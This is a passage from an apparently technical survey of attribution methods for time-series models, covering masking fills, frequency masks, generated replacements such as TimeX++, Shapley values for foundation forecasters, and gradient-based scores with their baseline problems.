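A fill of 10 leaves the mean unchanged and lowers the standard deviation only to about 0.95, so the untouched value of 11 becomes 1.05. Mean fill does less damage here, but it can still shift the window's statistics if the replaced stretch contains an unusual peak. The problem disappears if the explainer can apply its mask after rescaling. A layer that uses fixed averages stored during training also doesn't spread the change to untouched values.

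### Masks over frequencies

Some models respond to a periodic pattern across the whole series, so no single time step matters much. Frequency methods split the series into oscillations, mask some of them, and convert the rest back into a time series as input for *f*.

FreqRISE does this with random masks, 10,000 of them per explanation in its standard setting. It scores each frequency, or each combination of time and frequency, by how well the model's prediction survives when masks keep it. Frehr and colleagues warn that setting frequencies to zero can introduce artefacts. Their own method, XACT, learns a single mask between 0 and 1 by gradient descent. Its objective combines the change in the class probabilities with three penalties:

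- a sparsity penalty applies when the average mask entry exceeds a chosen limit;
- a smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes across time and frequency;
- an optional energy penalty discourages importance where the series has almost no signal.

Masking frequencies avoids abrupt gaps in time but creates other unrealistic series. If a mask removes an oscillation from one window and keeps it in the next, the oscillation starts suddenly at the border. The QRS spike is a sum of many frequencies, and removing some of them leaves ripples around it. The continuous wavelet transform, another way of splitting a series, stores overlapping information. If a mask empties one spot and the computer rebuilds the series, transforming it again will usually show some signal in the same spot, so the displayed mask doesn't exactly match what *f* received.

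Frehr and colleagues tested the methods on artificial telephone tones, where a pair of frequencies in one short time frame determined the class and up to four other tones were distractions. XACT had an AUPRC of 0.970 and FreqRISE 0.969. Of the two highest-scoring points in each signal, 97% were correct for XACT and 93% for FreqRISE. On spoken digits and sleep recordings, where the correct explanation is unknown, no method was best on every measure.

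When the researchers restored only the parts of the sleep recordings that FreqRISE ranked highest, the average probability of the correct class quickly reached 0.95, although the network classifies only 80% of the full recordings correctly. Frehr and colleagues note that this test closely resembles how FreqRISE computes its scores. The high probability could be because the masks removed misleading parts of the signal, or because the highest-ranked parts exploit quirks in how the network responds to unfamiliar recordings. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

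### What changes when researchers change the fill

In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023), Schlegel and Keim compared seven attribution methods using 16 ways of replacing values. They replaced more and more of the highest-scoring points and counted how many predictions changed class. They used convolutional networks on two engine-sensor datasets, FordA and FordB, and on household electricity data.

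The best-scoring method depended on the value used as the fill. On FordA, when stretches were replaced with an extremely low value, a plain gradient method ranked first with 2,088 of 3,601 predictions changed, just ahead of KernelSHAP with 2,049. With zeros, occlusion ranked first. On the electricity data, KernelSHAP did best with the dataset's maximum, while integrated gradients did well with its mean. The networks had overfitted (99% accuracy in training and 70% in testing on FordB), and Schlegel and Keim explained training examples. They also changed only the fill used for scoring and kept the attributions fixed, so the experiment shows that the fill can affect the ranking of methods, but not how much it would change a given heat map.

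Zhao and colleagues measured the second effect directly. They computed Shapley values using mean fill, values drawn from other windows, and conditional replacement from a simple Gaussian model. They tested an LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer and a linear forecaster on each of three datasets, which covered weather, the oil temperature of an electrical transformer, and exchange rates. In all nine cases, the most important channel was the same under every replacement method. They also calculated the average position of the important inputs within the 24-step window. Drawing from other windows moved this position by at most 1.4 steps. Conditional replacement moved it by about one step or less in eight cases and by three steps for the LSTM on exchange rates.

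That is encouraging for anyone who only needs a broad summary. But most of the importance profiles were nearly flat, so their average position lies near the middle of the window. The individual scores, which are what a heat map shows, could change a lot without moving that position.

Their other test had a much less stable result. They ranked the inputs by Shapley value, computed with mean fill, and removed them from the most to the least important. A ranking scored well if accuracy fell early. They compared it with occlusion and with PAX-TS, which perturbs small parts of the series at several scales. Three training runs of each of the nine cases gave 27 comparisons:

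| Fill used when removing inputs | Shapley ranking beats PAX-TS | Shapley ranking beats occlusion | Median Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 24 of 27 | 26 of 27 | 0.931 |
| Conditional replacement | 3 of 27 | 11 of 27 | 0.097 |

The rankings were identical in both rows, so the reversal comes entirely from the fill used in the test. It occurs partly because conditional replacement can often reconstruct a removed value from its neighbours, so removing that value reduces accuracy only slightly.

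Mean fill can also make a partly removed series worse than no information at all. The linear weather forecaster scored 1.95 under mean fill, and a score above 1 indicates that the remaining inputs are misleading the model. This can happen, for example, when a linear model multiplies one channel by 5 and its near copy by −4. If both channels are 2 above their means, the model correctly adds 2 to its forecast. After mean fill replaces the first channel, the model subtracts 8. The Shapley ranking removes the most helpful inputs first, so it tends to produce such combinations. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the advantage over PAX-TS under mean fill fell to 14 of 27.

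Conditional replacement was also an imperfect test. On the transformer data, the Gaussian model filled the gaps less accurately than the training mean in 22 of 72 checks. The original result did not hold even without that dataset, since the Shapley ranking then beat occlusion in only 5 of 18 comparisons. TempShap's original advantage therefore applies to users who will replace inputs with their means, for example to simplify a forecaster, but it is weak evidence that TempShap's maps describe the model's behaviour on real weather more faithfully.

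## Replacing removed values with realistic ones

Conditional replacement uses a second model to fill the gaps that an explainer makes. Its designer trains this replacement model on the same kind of series as *f*, so that it learns which values tend to occur together. To score part of a series, the explainer removes that part, draws plausible values for it given everything that remains, and runs *f* on the completed series. It repeats the draw many times and averages the outputs. In the Shapley formula, the value of a coalition S becomes

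v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

the average output of *f* over realistic series X that match the original on S.

At (12, 12), mean fill produced the pair (10, 12), which switched on the jump model's extra term. A replacement model that has learned the diagonal band would instead draw an x1 between 11 and 12. The rise then never exceeds 1, so the extra term stays at zero and the forecast stays at 12.

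The replacement should be a random draw, because a best guess is often unrealistic. Suppose neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.98, each value depends only on the one before, and the explainer removes 199 values between two that are both 2 units above the mean. The best guess for the middle of the gap is about 0.5 above the mean. Filling the gap with best guesses therefore produces a smooth curve that dips towards the mean, without the usual fluctuation. This avoids the jumps that filling with the mean creates at the edges of the gap, but the result is still unlike anything a sensor would record.

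Realistic filling can also undo the removal. If an explainer removes lead I from a twelve-lead ECG, a good replacement model restores it exactly from leads II and III, so occlusion gives lead I a score of zero. The same happens if the explainer removes only lead II or only lead III. Each zero correctly shows that *f* can do without that one lead, but *f* may still use it.

### Early methods

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2020) introduced FIT, short for "feature importance in time", in *What went wrong and when?* It explains models that update a prediction at every time step, such as a hospital risk score. To score a new reading, FIT keeps it and draws the other readings at that time step from a generator, given the patient's past and the reading it kept. The score is

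KL(now, before) − KL(now, kept),

where KL is the divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities. "Now" is the prediction from all the readings, "before" is the prediction one step earlier, and "kept" is the average prediction from the partly generated readings.

Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 20% to 80% when a new heart rate and a new blood pressure arrive. If we keep the new heart rate and draw blood pressures, the predicted risk is 75%, so the heart rate scores 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82. If we keep the new blood pressure and draw heart rates, the predicted risk is 30%, so the blood pressure scores 0.83 − 0.53 = 0.30. The heart rate therefore accounts for most of the rise.

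Realistic values did not guarantee accurate maps. Liu and colleagues reran two artificial tasks from the FIT paper and averaged each method's precision and recall over all score thresholds. FIT had lower precision than plain occlusion on both tasks (0.48 against 0.89, and 0.45 against 0.90) but higher recall (0.43 against 0.37, and 0.59 against 0.30). Averaging over thresholds favours methods whose scores lie close to 0 or 1, so the comparison does not depend only on how the methods rank the points.

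Meng, Wagner and Triguero's (2023) *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* applies generated replacements to time-series classifiers. It combines a generative model, which keeps the altered series close to the training data, with a search for the parts of the series that most affect the classifier's output.

Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that blurred or learned fills often stay close to the original values and so still carry evidence for the predicted class. Their method, ContraLSP, trains a network to generate replacements that resemble a contrasting group. It sorts the replacement series into two clusters by distance, without using class labels, and adds a loss that draws each one towards the other cluster. Another penalty pulls the replacements towards zero. The mask then has to keep the original values needed to preserve the prediction despite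 the contrary evidence around them.

This approach addresses leaked evidence more directly than realism. The contrastive loss compares replacement series with one another, not with training series, so it does not measure whether a replacement looks real. It also made little difference in Liu and colleagues' tests. Without it, precision fell from 0.98 to 0.97 on one task and from 0.90 to 0.88 on the other, while recall fell by 0.01 on both. Removing the component that smooths the mask over time lowered precision more, to 0.92 and 0.77. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may not contrast strongly enough, because the method uses no labels.

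### How TimeX++ works

The August 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues on TimeX++ makes the strongest claim for generated replacements. The method builds on the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping as little of an input as possible while preserving what determines the output. Formally, it looks for a part X′ of the series X that minimises

I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y),

where Y is the label that *f* predicts, α sets the balance, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Computing these terms exactly is impractical for long series, so TimeX++ substitutes penalties that a neural network can minimise.

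A mask extractor reads the series and outputs a probability π of keeping each value. The method then samples a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities. Sampling would normally block the gradients, so during training the gradients skip that step. Each value also incurs the penalty

π ln(π / r) + (1 − π) ln[(1 − π) / (1 − r)],

which is zero when π equals a chosen rate r. Zheng and colleagues say that this enforces sparse and decisive masks. At their default r of 0.5 it does neither, because the penalty is zero at π = 0.5 and 0.37 at both 0.1 and 0.9. It charges as much for dropping a value as for keeping it, and it charges most for certainty. The map can still rank the values well if those that *f* needs rise towards 1 while the rest stay near one half. A further penalty discourages differences between neighbouring probabilities.

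To turn the mask into a complete series, TimeX++ first makes a rough reference series that keeps the chosen values and fills the rest with random values from the dataset. The generator network then takes the original series and the mask as input and produces a smoother series. A squared-error penalty keeps its output close to the reference.

The label-consistency term runs *f* on the generated series and penalises any departure from the original prediction. It is the only part of the objective that involves *f*. The distribution penalty is a KL divergence that compares the generated series, as a group, with a comparison set. Training minimises the sum

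label consistency + α × (mask penalties) + β × (distribution penalty + distance from reference).

Once trained, the extractor needs only one pass per series. On three real datasets, TimeX++ ran about 650 to 4,150 times faster than Dynamask. Training took 3 to 15 minutes per data split.

TimeX++ had the highest AUPRC of the seven methods on four artificial datasets and one of ECGs when the black-box model was a Transformer. Its scores ranged from 0.660 on the ECGs to 0.947 on one of the artificial datasets. With a convolutional network, however, integrated gradients scored higher on one artificial dataset, at 0.991 compared with 0.913 for TimeX++.

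Zheng and colleagues also removed the top-scoring 10% of values from five real datasets, filled the gaps with the mean or with zeros, and measured how well the classifier still performed. Elsewhere in the paper, they call this kind of query unreliable. On brain recordings of epilepsy, removing the values Dynamask chose lowered performance slightly more under mean fill (to 0.816, against 0.845 for TimeX++). Under zero fill, removing TimeX++'s choices lowered it slightly more (to 0.355, against 0.361 for Dynamask). Both differences are within the reported error, but changing the fill affected the results far more than changing the explainer did.

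### Whether the penalty eliminates the problem

Zheng and colleagues write that the distribution penalty "mathematically eliminates the OOD [out-of-distribution] problem". The idea behind this is sound, because the exact KL divergence from generated series to real ones is infinite if the generator has any chance of producing a series in a region where real ones never occur. A generator with a small exact divergence would therefore almost never leave the training support.

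TimeX++ minimises a weaker quantity, a divergence estimated from a finite sample. The estimate describes the generated series as a group, so it can miss a few impossible series among many ordinary ones. The penalty is also only one term in the loss, and training may leave the divergence larger if that improves label consistency. The choice of comparison set matters even more. The theoretical part of the paper compares generated series with real data, but the description of the attribution method compares them with the reference series, which splice real and random values together. A generator that matched the reference series perfectly would reproduce the splices.

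The generated series had a lower estimated distance from the data than fixed fills did in most comparisons. Removing the penalty lowered AUPRC by 0.061, 0.011 and 0.018 on the three datasets where Zheng and colleagues tried it, so the penalty helps, but most of the method's accuracy does not depend on it.

A realistic series can still give a false map, because the label-consistency term scores *f* and the generator together. The generator receives the full original series, including the values the mask is supposed to hide. Suppose *f* diagnoses heart block from the PR interval, and the mask keeps only the QRS spikes. The generator can put the P wave back in its original position. *f* then gives the same diagnosis, which satisfies the label-consistency term, and the map marks the QRS spikes as important.

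The squared-error penalty discourages this but may be too weak to prevent it. The ECG series have 360 values, so redrawing ten of them, each half a unit from the reference, adds only 10 × 0.25 / 360 ≈ 0.007 to the penalty. If *f* would otherwise give the original class a probability of 5%, restoring the diagnosis lowers the label-consistency loss by about 3. The squared-error penalty alone would outweigh that reduction only if its weight β were above about 430. The extractor could instead learn to keep the P wave, which would give a correct map, but the objective does not require it to.

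Without the squared-error penalty, TimeX++'s AUPRC fell sharply to 0.194, 0.069 and 0.152, as one would expect if a generator without this penalty can satisfy *f* whatever the mask hides. The experiments do not show how often a trained TimeX++ restores evidence that the mask removed. Anyone with a trained model could test for this leakage by fixing the mask and the kept values, swapping the hidden values for another patient's, and running the generator again. If the output of *f* follows the hidden values, the generator is passing on information about them.

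In another of their ablations (tests that remove one component), they dropped the label-consistency term. AUPRC fell below 0.23 on the two artificial datasets but only to 0.621 on the ECGs. The objective no longer involved *f*, yet its ECG maps still scored higher than those of the best competing method (0.472). The ECG benchmark treats the QRS complex as the correct answer, and an extractor can evidently find much of it without using *f*. A high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map describes *f*.

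Conditional replacement can restore hidden evidence whenever the kept values predict the hidden ones, even if the generator receives only the kept values. The map reflects both how *f* uses the kept values and what the replacement model infers from them, so a different replacement model can change the map while *f* stays the same.

### Models that accept missing inputs

Some models can run with part of the input missing, so an explainer can withhold an input instead of inventing a replacement value for it. Time-series foundation models are large forecasters pretrained on many different series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. Several accept histories of any length up to a limit and a variable set of covariates, which are additional series such as temperature.

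In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) computed Shapley values this way for Chronos-2, a Transformer built for time series, and TabPFN-TS, which treats forecasting as prediction from a table with one row for each hour. Both models forecast the next 24 hours of electricity load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

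The researchers divided the input into seven groups: the last day of load, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, all earlier load, temperature, solar irradiance, and a flag for Sundays and holidays. Seven groups form only 128 coalitions, so they could evaluate all of them and get exact Shapley values. How they withheld a group depended on the model:

| Withheld input | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
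|---|---|---|
| Oldest load | Start the history later | Start the history later |
| Recent or middle load | Mark the values as missing | Delete the rows |
| A covariate | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Everything | Use the mean load of the past 48 weeks | Use the mean load of the past year |

Explaining one forecast took about 5 seconds for Chronos-2 and about 6 minutes for TabPFN-TS. Coarse grouping keeps these times down, but the resulting map gives one score for the whole last day instead of one for each hour. Splitting the last day into 24 hourly groups would raise the number of groups to 30 and the number of coalitions to about a billion.

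A model can accept gaps in its input without having learned to handle them. These queries are in-distribution only if the model's pretraining included similar tasks, with short as well as long histories, and with the same kind of target both with and without its covariates. Pretraining must also have included long gaps just before the forecast begins, since withholding the last day turns a forecast of 1 to 24 hours ahead into one of 25 to 48 hours ahead. If pretraining included only scattered missing values, a query with a missing week is still off-distribution. Suitable pretraining would bring such queries into distribution, as Hase, Xie and Bansal did for text classifiers by training them on partly hidden texts.

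Hertel and colleagues tested part of this requirement by measuring how accuracy depends on the length of the history. TabPFN-TS had an average error of 163 MW with a year of history and 549 MW with one week. A simple rule that repeats the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday) had an error of 326 MW. Chronos-2 beat this rule even with one week. (The paper's appendix states that both models beat the rule at every length, which contradicts the 549 MW in the same paragraph.) A model naturally loses some accuracy when it has less information, but the rule uses very little history and still did better than TabPFN-TS with one week. One of the 128 coalitions contains exactly the last week of load and all the covariates, so TabPFN-TS forecasts this poor enter the Shapley average. The tests did not isolate gaps at the end of the history.

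Past load accounted for 89% of the total importance for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS. Load from more than four weeks earlier accounted for 29% for TabPFN-TS and 24% for Chronos-2. Hertel and colleagues suggest that TabPFN-TS needs more history because it was pretrained on tables rather than time series. If so, part of that 29% measures how poorly the model performs without a long history, rather than which old measurements shaped a particular forecast.

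The covariates received only 11% of the importance for Chronos-2, although including them cut its error by 27%. These figures are compatible because the importance scores measure how far each group of inputs moves the forecast, and past load supplies most of the ordinary daily pattern. The covariates matter less often, when the load departs from that pattern.

The scores matched what engineers know about electricity demand. Holidays lowered the forecast, colder weather raised it on cool days, and less sunshine raised it because rooftop solar panels supplied less power. This makes the explanations plausible, but the researchers did not compare them with a known correct answer. Explanations that misrepresent the model might also meet these expectations, and a faithful explanation of a poor forecaster might violate all of them.

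Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, extended the method to the forecasters TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. They found that TimesFM-3 would fill marked gaps with zeros or by interpolation, which leaks withheld information. They avoided this by passing the gap positions directly to the model's internal mask. Anyone using the ordinary missing-value marker would have unknowingly explained an interpolated series.

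Other design choices affect the scores. Some of Kreusel and colleagues' covariates are average profiles, such as the mean load for each hour and weekday. They computed these from the full history and left them unchanged when they withheld part of it, so the profiles still reflect some of the withheld load. They did this deliberately, to measure how much a model relies on the profile as supplied. They also used the mean of the history as the forecast whenever a coalition contained no past values of the target. Adding a covariate to an empty coalition therefore changes nothing, and with five groups this comparison makes up a fifth of the covariate's score.

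The accuracy results are a partial check on the attributions. On a holiday in the Madrid traffic data, two calendar profiles pushed TiRex-2's forecast in opposite directions and nearly cancelled, and the model predicted too much traffic. Across nine datasets, the same pair of profiles lowered TiRex-2's scaled error on holidays only from 2.16 to 2.10, while a single combined profile lowered it to 1.26. The attribution suggests that the pair helped so little because the two effects nearly cancelled, but one illustrated day cannot establish the cause for all nine datasets.

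### The dispute over what to explain

Realistic replacement can give credit to an input the model ignores, and a better generator doesn't fix this. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in real series, with an average of 10, and the model H = x2 receives (12, 12). The expected forecast is 10 when both values are unknown and 12 when either is known, because the other must then also be 12. Whichever value comes first in the Shapley ordering therefore gets the full credit of 2, and the other gets nothing. Averaged over both orderings, each value gets a conditional Shapley value of 1, although the model never uses x1.

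The main alternative is interventional attribution, which changes some of the model's inputs without letting the others respond. Mean fill is its simplest version. The two approaches give different scores at (12, 12):

| Model | Conditional scores for x1 and x2 | Mean-fill scores for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model, returns x2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Jump model | 1 and 1 | −1 and 3 |
| A model that returns x1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |

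Conditional scores depend only on a model's outputs on realistic series, so models that give the same outputs on all such series get the same scores. The jump model's dormant term therefore can't distort the scores, but the scores also can't distinguish a model that uses x1 from one that uses x2.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional scores. The data manifold is the thin region where real inputs lie, and they object that the usual calculations evaluate the model on inputs that could not occur. They propose using either a generative model that fills in the missing features or a network that learns the average output for each coalition directly. They also point out that interventional scores can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. For example, a hospital model might ignore a patient's recorded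 sex but use measurements that reveal it. The interventional score for sex is then zero, while the conditional score is not.

The strongest argument for realistic replacement values is that the data cannot distinguish the plain model from the model that returns x1. The difference in their interventional scores therefore comes from inputs on which neither model was trained or tested. That difference is of little use to a researcher who wants to know which parts of a heartbeat carry information about a disease.

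Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) reach the opposite conclusion in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers given to the algorithm. Two heart measurements may influence each other, but a programmer can change one number in the input array without changing the other. The model's output depends causally on these numbers, so they argue that dropping a feature means drawing its value independently of the others. On this view, a score of 1 for x1 is wrong, because changing x1 alone never affects the plain model's forecast.

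This argument is strongest when someone will act on individual inputs. If an engineer disconnects the sensor that supplies x1, the plain model's forecasts will not change, so the interventional score of zero is the right one to use. A developer who relied on the conditional score would also search the code for a use of x1 that does not exist.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on their purpose. They favour interventional scores for credit decisions, where an applicant may want to know which changes would alter the model's output, and conditional scores for biological discovery, where the aim is to learn about relations in the data.

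Neither choice solves the problem for time series, because neighbouring values predict each other so well. Suppose a stretch of 50 values is always level at 12, the average is again 10, and the model uses only the last value. Each value then gets a conditional score of 2/50, or 0.04, so the heat map shows an even band that doesn't reveal that the model used only one value. An interventional map would identify that value for a model this simple. For a more complicated network, changing one value in a level stretch creates the kind of notch on which the network behaves unreliably.

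The conditional score for x1 is therefore unfaithful to the plain model. An interventional score is faithful, but it may depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. Users need to know which score a heat map shows, because the same colour can mean either that the model uses a value or that the value helps to predict others the model uses.

Withholding inputs from a foundation model gives scores closer to conditional ones. A good forecaster infers what it can about a missing input from the rest, so two inputs with the same information tend to share the credit. Hertel and colleagues found that the holiday flag had little effect on Chronos-2's forecasts for Sundays and Mondays, because the model could infer the weekly pattern from past load. TabPFN-TS used the flag much more on those days. The scores therefore depend partly on how well each model can infer the day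 without the flag.

### When the replacement model is out of date

A replacement model can itself fail under deployment shift. It learned from past series which values are plausible, and it will keep producing the same kind of values after the real series have changed.

Suppose a replacement model has learned to estimate either value as 10 plus nine-tenths of the other value's distance from 10. At (12, 12) it replaces x1 with 11.8, which is harmless. A new sensor then reads 20 units higher, so the same conditions produce (32, 32). The jump model forecasts 32, which is correct if the new sensor also records the next value. But the replacement model estimates x1 as 29.8. The apparent rise of 2.2, from 29.8 to 32, switches on the jump model's extra term, so the forecast becomes 34.4 and x1 gets an occlusion score of −2.4. The jump model handles the new sensor's readings correctly but fails on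 the altered series that the explainer created.

Replacement can fail less visibly when the level stays the same. A replacement model trained on mostly healthy patients may fill a gap in a rare abnormal heartbeat with the shape of a normal one. The completed trace looks realistic, but the replacement has removed more evidence than the mask did, so the map will overstate the importance of the missing part. This error will become more common if a clinic begins to treat more patients with such heartbeats, even if *f* diagnoses them well.

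Retraining the replacement model on recent series can correct these errors, but it requires enough recent data and changes the maps even when *f* and the explained series stay the same. An auditor comparing maps of the same ECG made in different years therefore needs to know which replacement model and which version of *f* were used for each map.

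## Methods that use the model's gradients

Gradient methods use the derivatives of *f* with respect to its inputs, which software computes by working backwards through the network, so they do not need replacement values. Training usually penalises errors in the outputs but not in these derivatives, so a model can forecast well even if the data did not determine them.

### From slopes to scores

The plain gradient, often called saliency, scores each value xᵢ by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. This score measures sensitivity, or how fast the output would change if xᵢ changed slightly. Gradient times input uses xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ as the score instead. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up to the output, so they measure contributions. Multiplying by xᵢ also makes zero an implicit baseline, because a value of zero always gets a score of zero.

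The slope at a single point can miss a strong influence. If a two-class network converts a raw score z into a probability p with the logistic function, the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.029 when p is 97% and 0.001 when p is 99.9%. The output therefore becomes flatter as the classifier becomes more confident, even with respect to the evidence that made it confident.

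Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of points on the path. The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, derive completeness from the fundamental theorem for line integrals, and it holds for curved paths as well as straight ones.

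These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations. Across 500 points, the signed scores from plain gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from gradient times input and similar methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). This is because plain gradients measure the forecast's sensitivity to each input, while the other methods measure each input's contribution relative to zero.

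### Slopes at familiar and unfamiliar inputs

At (10, 10), the plain, jump and level models all have a slope of 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. The input (6, 6) is below every level in the training data. There, the level model forecasts 12 instead of 6, and its slopes are −3 for x1 and 1 for x2. This gradient is accurate because x1 does affect the forecast at that point, so the error is in the forecast.

Slopes can also be meaningless when the input resembles the training data. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, models with different slopes can fit it equally well. For example, the model x2 + c(x1 − x2) forecasts x2 on every real series for any c, but its slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are c and 1 − c. With c = 50, they are 50 and −49. The data determine only the sum of the slopes, which is 1.

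A standard ECG has this kind of relation, because leads I, II and III always satisfy I − II + III = 0. Adding a multiple of that expression to a network's output changes the gradient for each of the three leads but does not change any prediction. Because every training input obeys the relation, plain gradient descent leaves the part of the first layer's weights that responds to I − II + III at its random starting value, much as it leaves the extra terms in the jump and level models.

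Most relations between neighbouring values are only approximate, and the remaining variation provides some information about the slopes during training, though it may not be much. If x2 − x1 varies by only 0.05 in either direction, the average slopes of two models across that range can differ by 0.2 even if their forecasts never differ by more than 0.01.

The Lorenz experiment fits this argument. The network forecast held-out data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999 out of a possible 1. Yet Higgs and colleagues found that its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from those of the true equations in places where it forecast best. This shows that a network can forecast extremely well even when its slopes differ from those of the real system. It is not evidence that the gradients were inaccurate for the network itself, because the comparison was with the true equations.

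Further from the data, a network's architecture largely determines the slopes. ReLU networks, which are built from the unit max(0, z), divide the input space into a finite number of regions and apply one linear formula in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input that is repeatedly scaled up eventually enters a region it never leaves, after which the slopes of the network's raw class scores stay constant. If no two classes have identical slopes in that region, the confidence in one class also approaches 100% for almost every starting input.

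The level model behaves the same way below x1 = 8, where its slope for x1 stays at −3 however far x1 falls. The theorem covers inputs scaled up without limit, not the scaled-down copies between a zero baseline and a heart trace. But those copies may also fall in regions with no training series, where the data constrain the slopes only indirectly, through weights that the network also uses in other regions.

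### When the path leaves the training data

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients at (10, 10) uses the model's gradients at the points (10α, 10α), for α from 0 to 1. Most of these points lie outside the support of the training data, even though the input itself is ordinary and all three forecasts are sound.

| Model | Plain gradient for x1 and x2 | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients, zero baseline |
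|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 and 1 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Jump model | 0 and 1 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Level model | 0 and 1 | 0 and 10 | −24 and 10 |

The jump model gets correct scores because the two values stay equal along the whole path, so the series never rises by more than 1. Occlusion with zero fill gave x1 a score of −18 for the same model and series. The level model gets an incorrect score for x1 because x1 is below 8 for the first 80% of the path, where its slope is −3. Its score is therefore 10 × 0.8 × (−3) = −24.

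Completeness holds in both cases. The jump model's scores add up to 10, which is its forecast of 10 minus its output of 0 at the baseline. The level model's scores add up to −14, which is its forecast of 10 minus its output of 24 at the baseline. The 24 is an extrapolation, but the scores still add up exactly, so checking the total cannot reveal the problem. A more distant baseline makes the error larger. With a baseline of (−90, −90), x1 is below 8 on 98% of the path, and its score is −294.

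How much this matters for a trained network depends on where along the path its output changes. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier whose output barely changed over the last 70% of the path from a black image. Nearly all of the total attribution therefore came from images at less than a third of their normal brightness. The equivalent on an ECG would be heartbeats at less than a third of their normal height. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a related problem in language models, where gradients near the zero baseline were so large that the unfamiliar part of the path dominated the integral. Neither result comes from time series, and time-series networks may behave differently.

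Some networks rescale each window by its own mean and standard deviation. Shrinking the whole window does not change what the later layers receive, so a classifier with this rescaling gives the same output everywhere on the path from the zero baseline to the input, except at zero. When the window is scaled by α, the gradients grow in proportion to 1/α, because a fixed change matters more in a smaller window. With 50 evenly spaced points, ending at the input, integrated gradients returns gradient times input multiplied by about 4.5. With 300 points the factor is about 6.3, and the exact integral has no finite value. Real networks add a small constant before dividing, which makes the integral finite but dependent on that constant. A completeness check can reveal this problem, because the scores add up to about zero while the outputs at the series and the baseline usually differ.

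If a forecaster restores the original mean and scale to its output, its gradients are the same at every point on the integration path, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input.

### When zero changes its meaning

In the experiments above, the model varied and the baseline was fixed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant m to every input and corrected for it inside the network, so that the model's behaviour stayed the same. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b, the corrected unit uses the bias b − w·m, so it produces the same value for x + m as the original did for x. All later layers therefore receive the same numbers.

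The researchers compared two networks on handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Both networks had the same predictions and plain gradients, but gradient times input gave them different attribution maps, as did integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the data. This baseline failed when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, because a single minimum for the whole dataset could not match the shift at each pixel.

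A change of units has the same effect. A forecaster converted from Celsius to kelvin can make the same forecasts, but its zero baseline moves from the freezing point of water to absolute zero, 273.15 degrees lower. A sensor offset also moves the baseline if an engineer corrects for it inside the model. Suppose a new sensor reads 20 units too high, and the engineer subtracts 20 from both values before applying the level model. The series (10, 10) is now recorded as (30, 30), and the forecast is still 10, but the integrated gradients attributions from zero change from −24 and 10 to −84 and 30. Without the correction, the forecast could change too, which would be a case of deployment shift.

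Kindermans and colleagues conclude that an attribution method should give the same map when such a change does not affect the model's behaviour. Both maps are correct, since one compares the series with 0 on the old scale and the other with −20, but few users would know that the comparison had changed. Moving the baseline along with the data solves the problem. In a multichannel recording, each channel's mean can serve as its baseline because it shifts with the channel's offset. Rescaling each channel by its mean and standard deviation before training also removes differences in units.

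A baseline should also resemble the model's training data. With a baseline at the training mean, (10, 10), integrated gradients gives the two values in the series (12, 12) scores of 0 and 2 for all three example models, because the whole path stays inside the diagonal band. Mean fill gave x1 a score of −2 for the jump model on the same series. But the mean of many real series often resembles none of them. Higgs and colleagues warn that the mean state of a physical system may never occur.

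In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use a resting ECG as the baseline. They argue that no physiological condition produces a trace of zeros, and that cardiologists already judge a trace by how it differs from a resting one. Because the two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat, the method shifts the resting trace by up to one beat to find the best match. (The shift in the title is this shift in time, not a constant offset.) Without alignment, the halfway point of the path between the recordings would contain two sets of QRS spikes, each at half height.

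A single time shift cannot align every beat if the heart rates differ. At a resting rate of 60 beats a minute, the spikes are 1 second apart, while at 90 beats a minute they are 0.67 seconds apart. If one pair of spikes lines up, the next pair is off by a third of a second.

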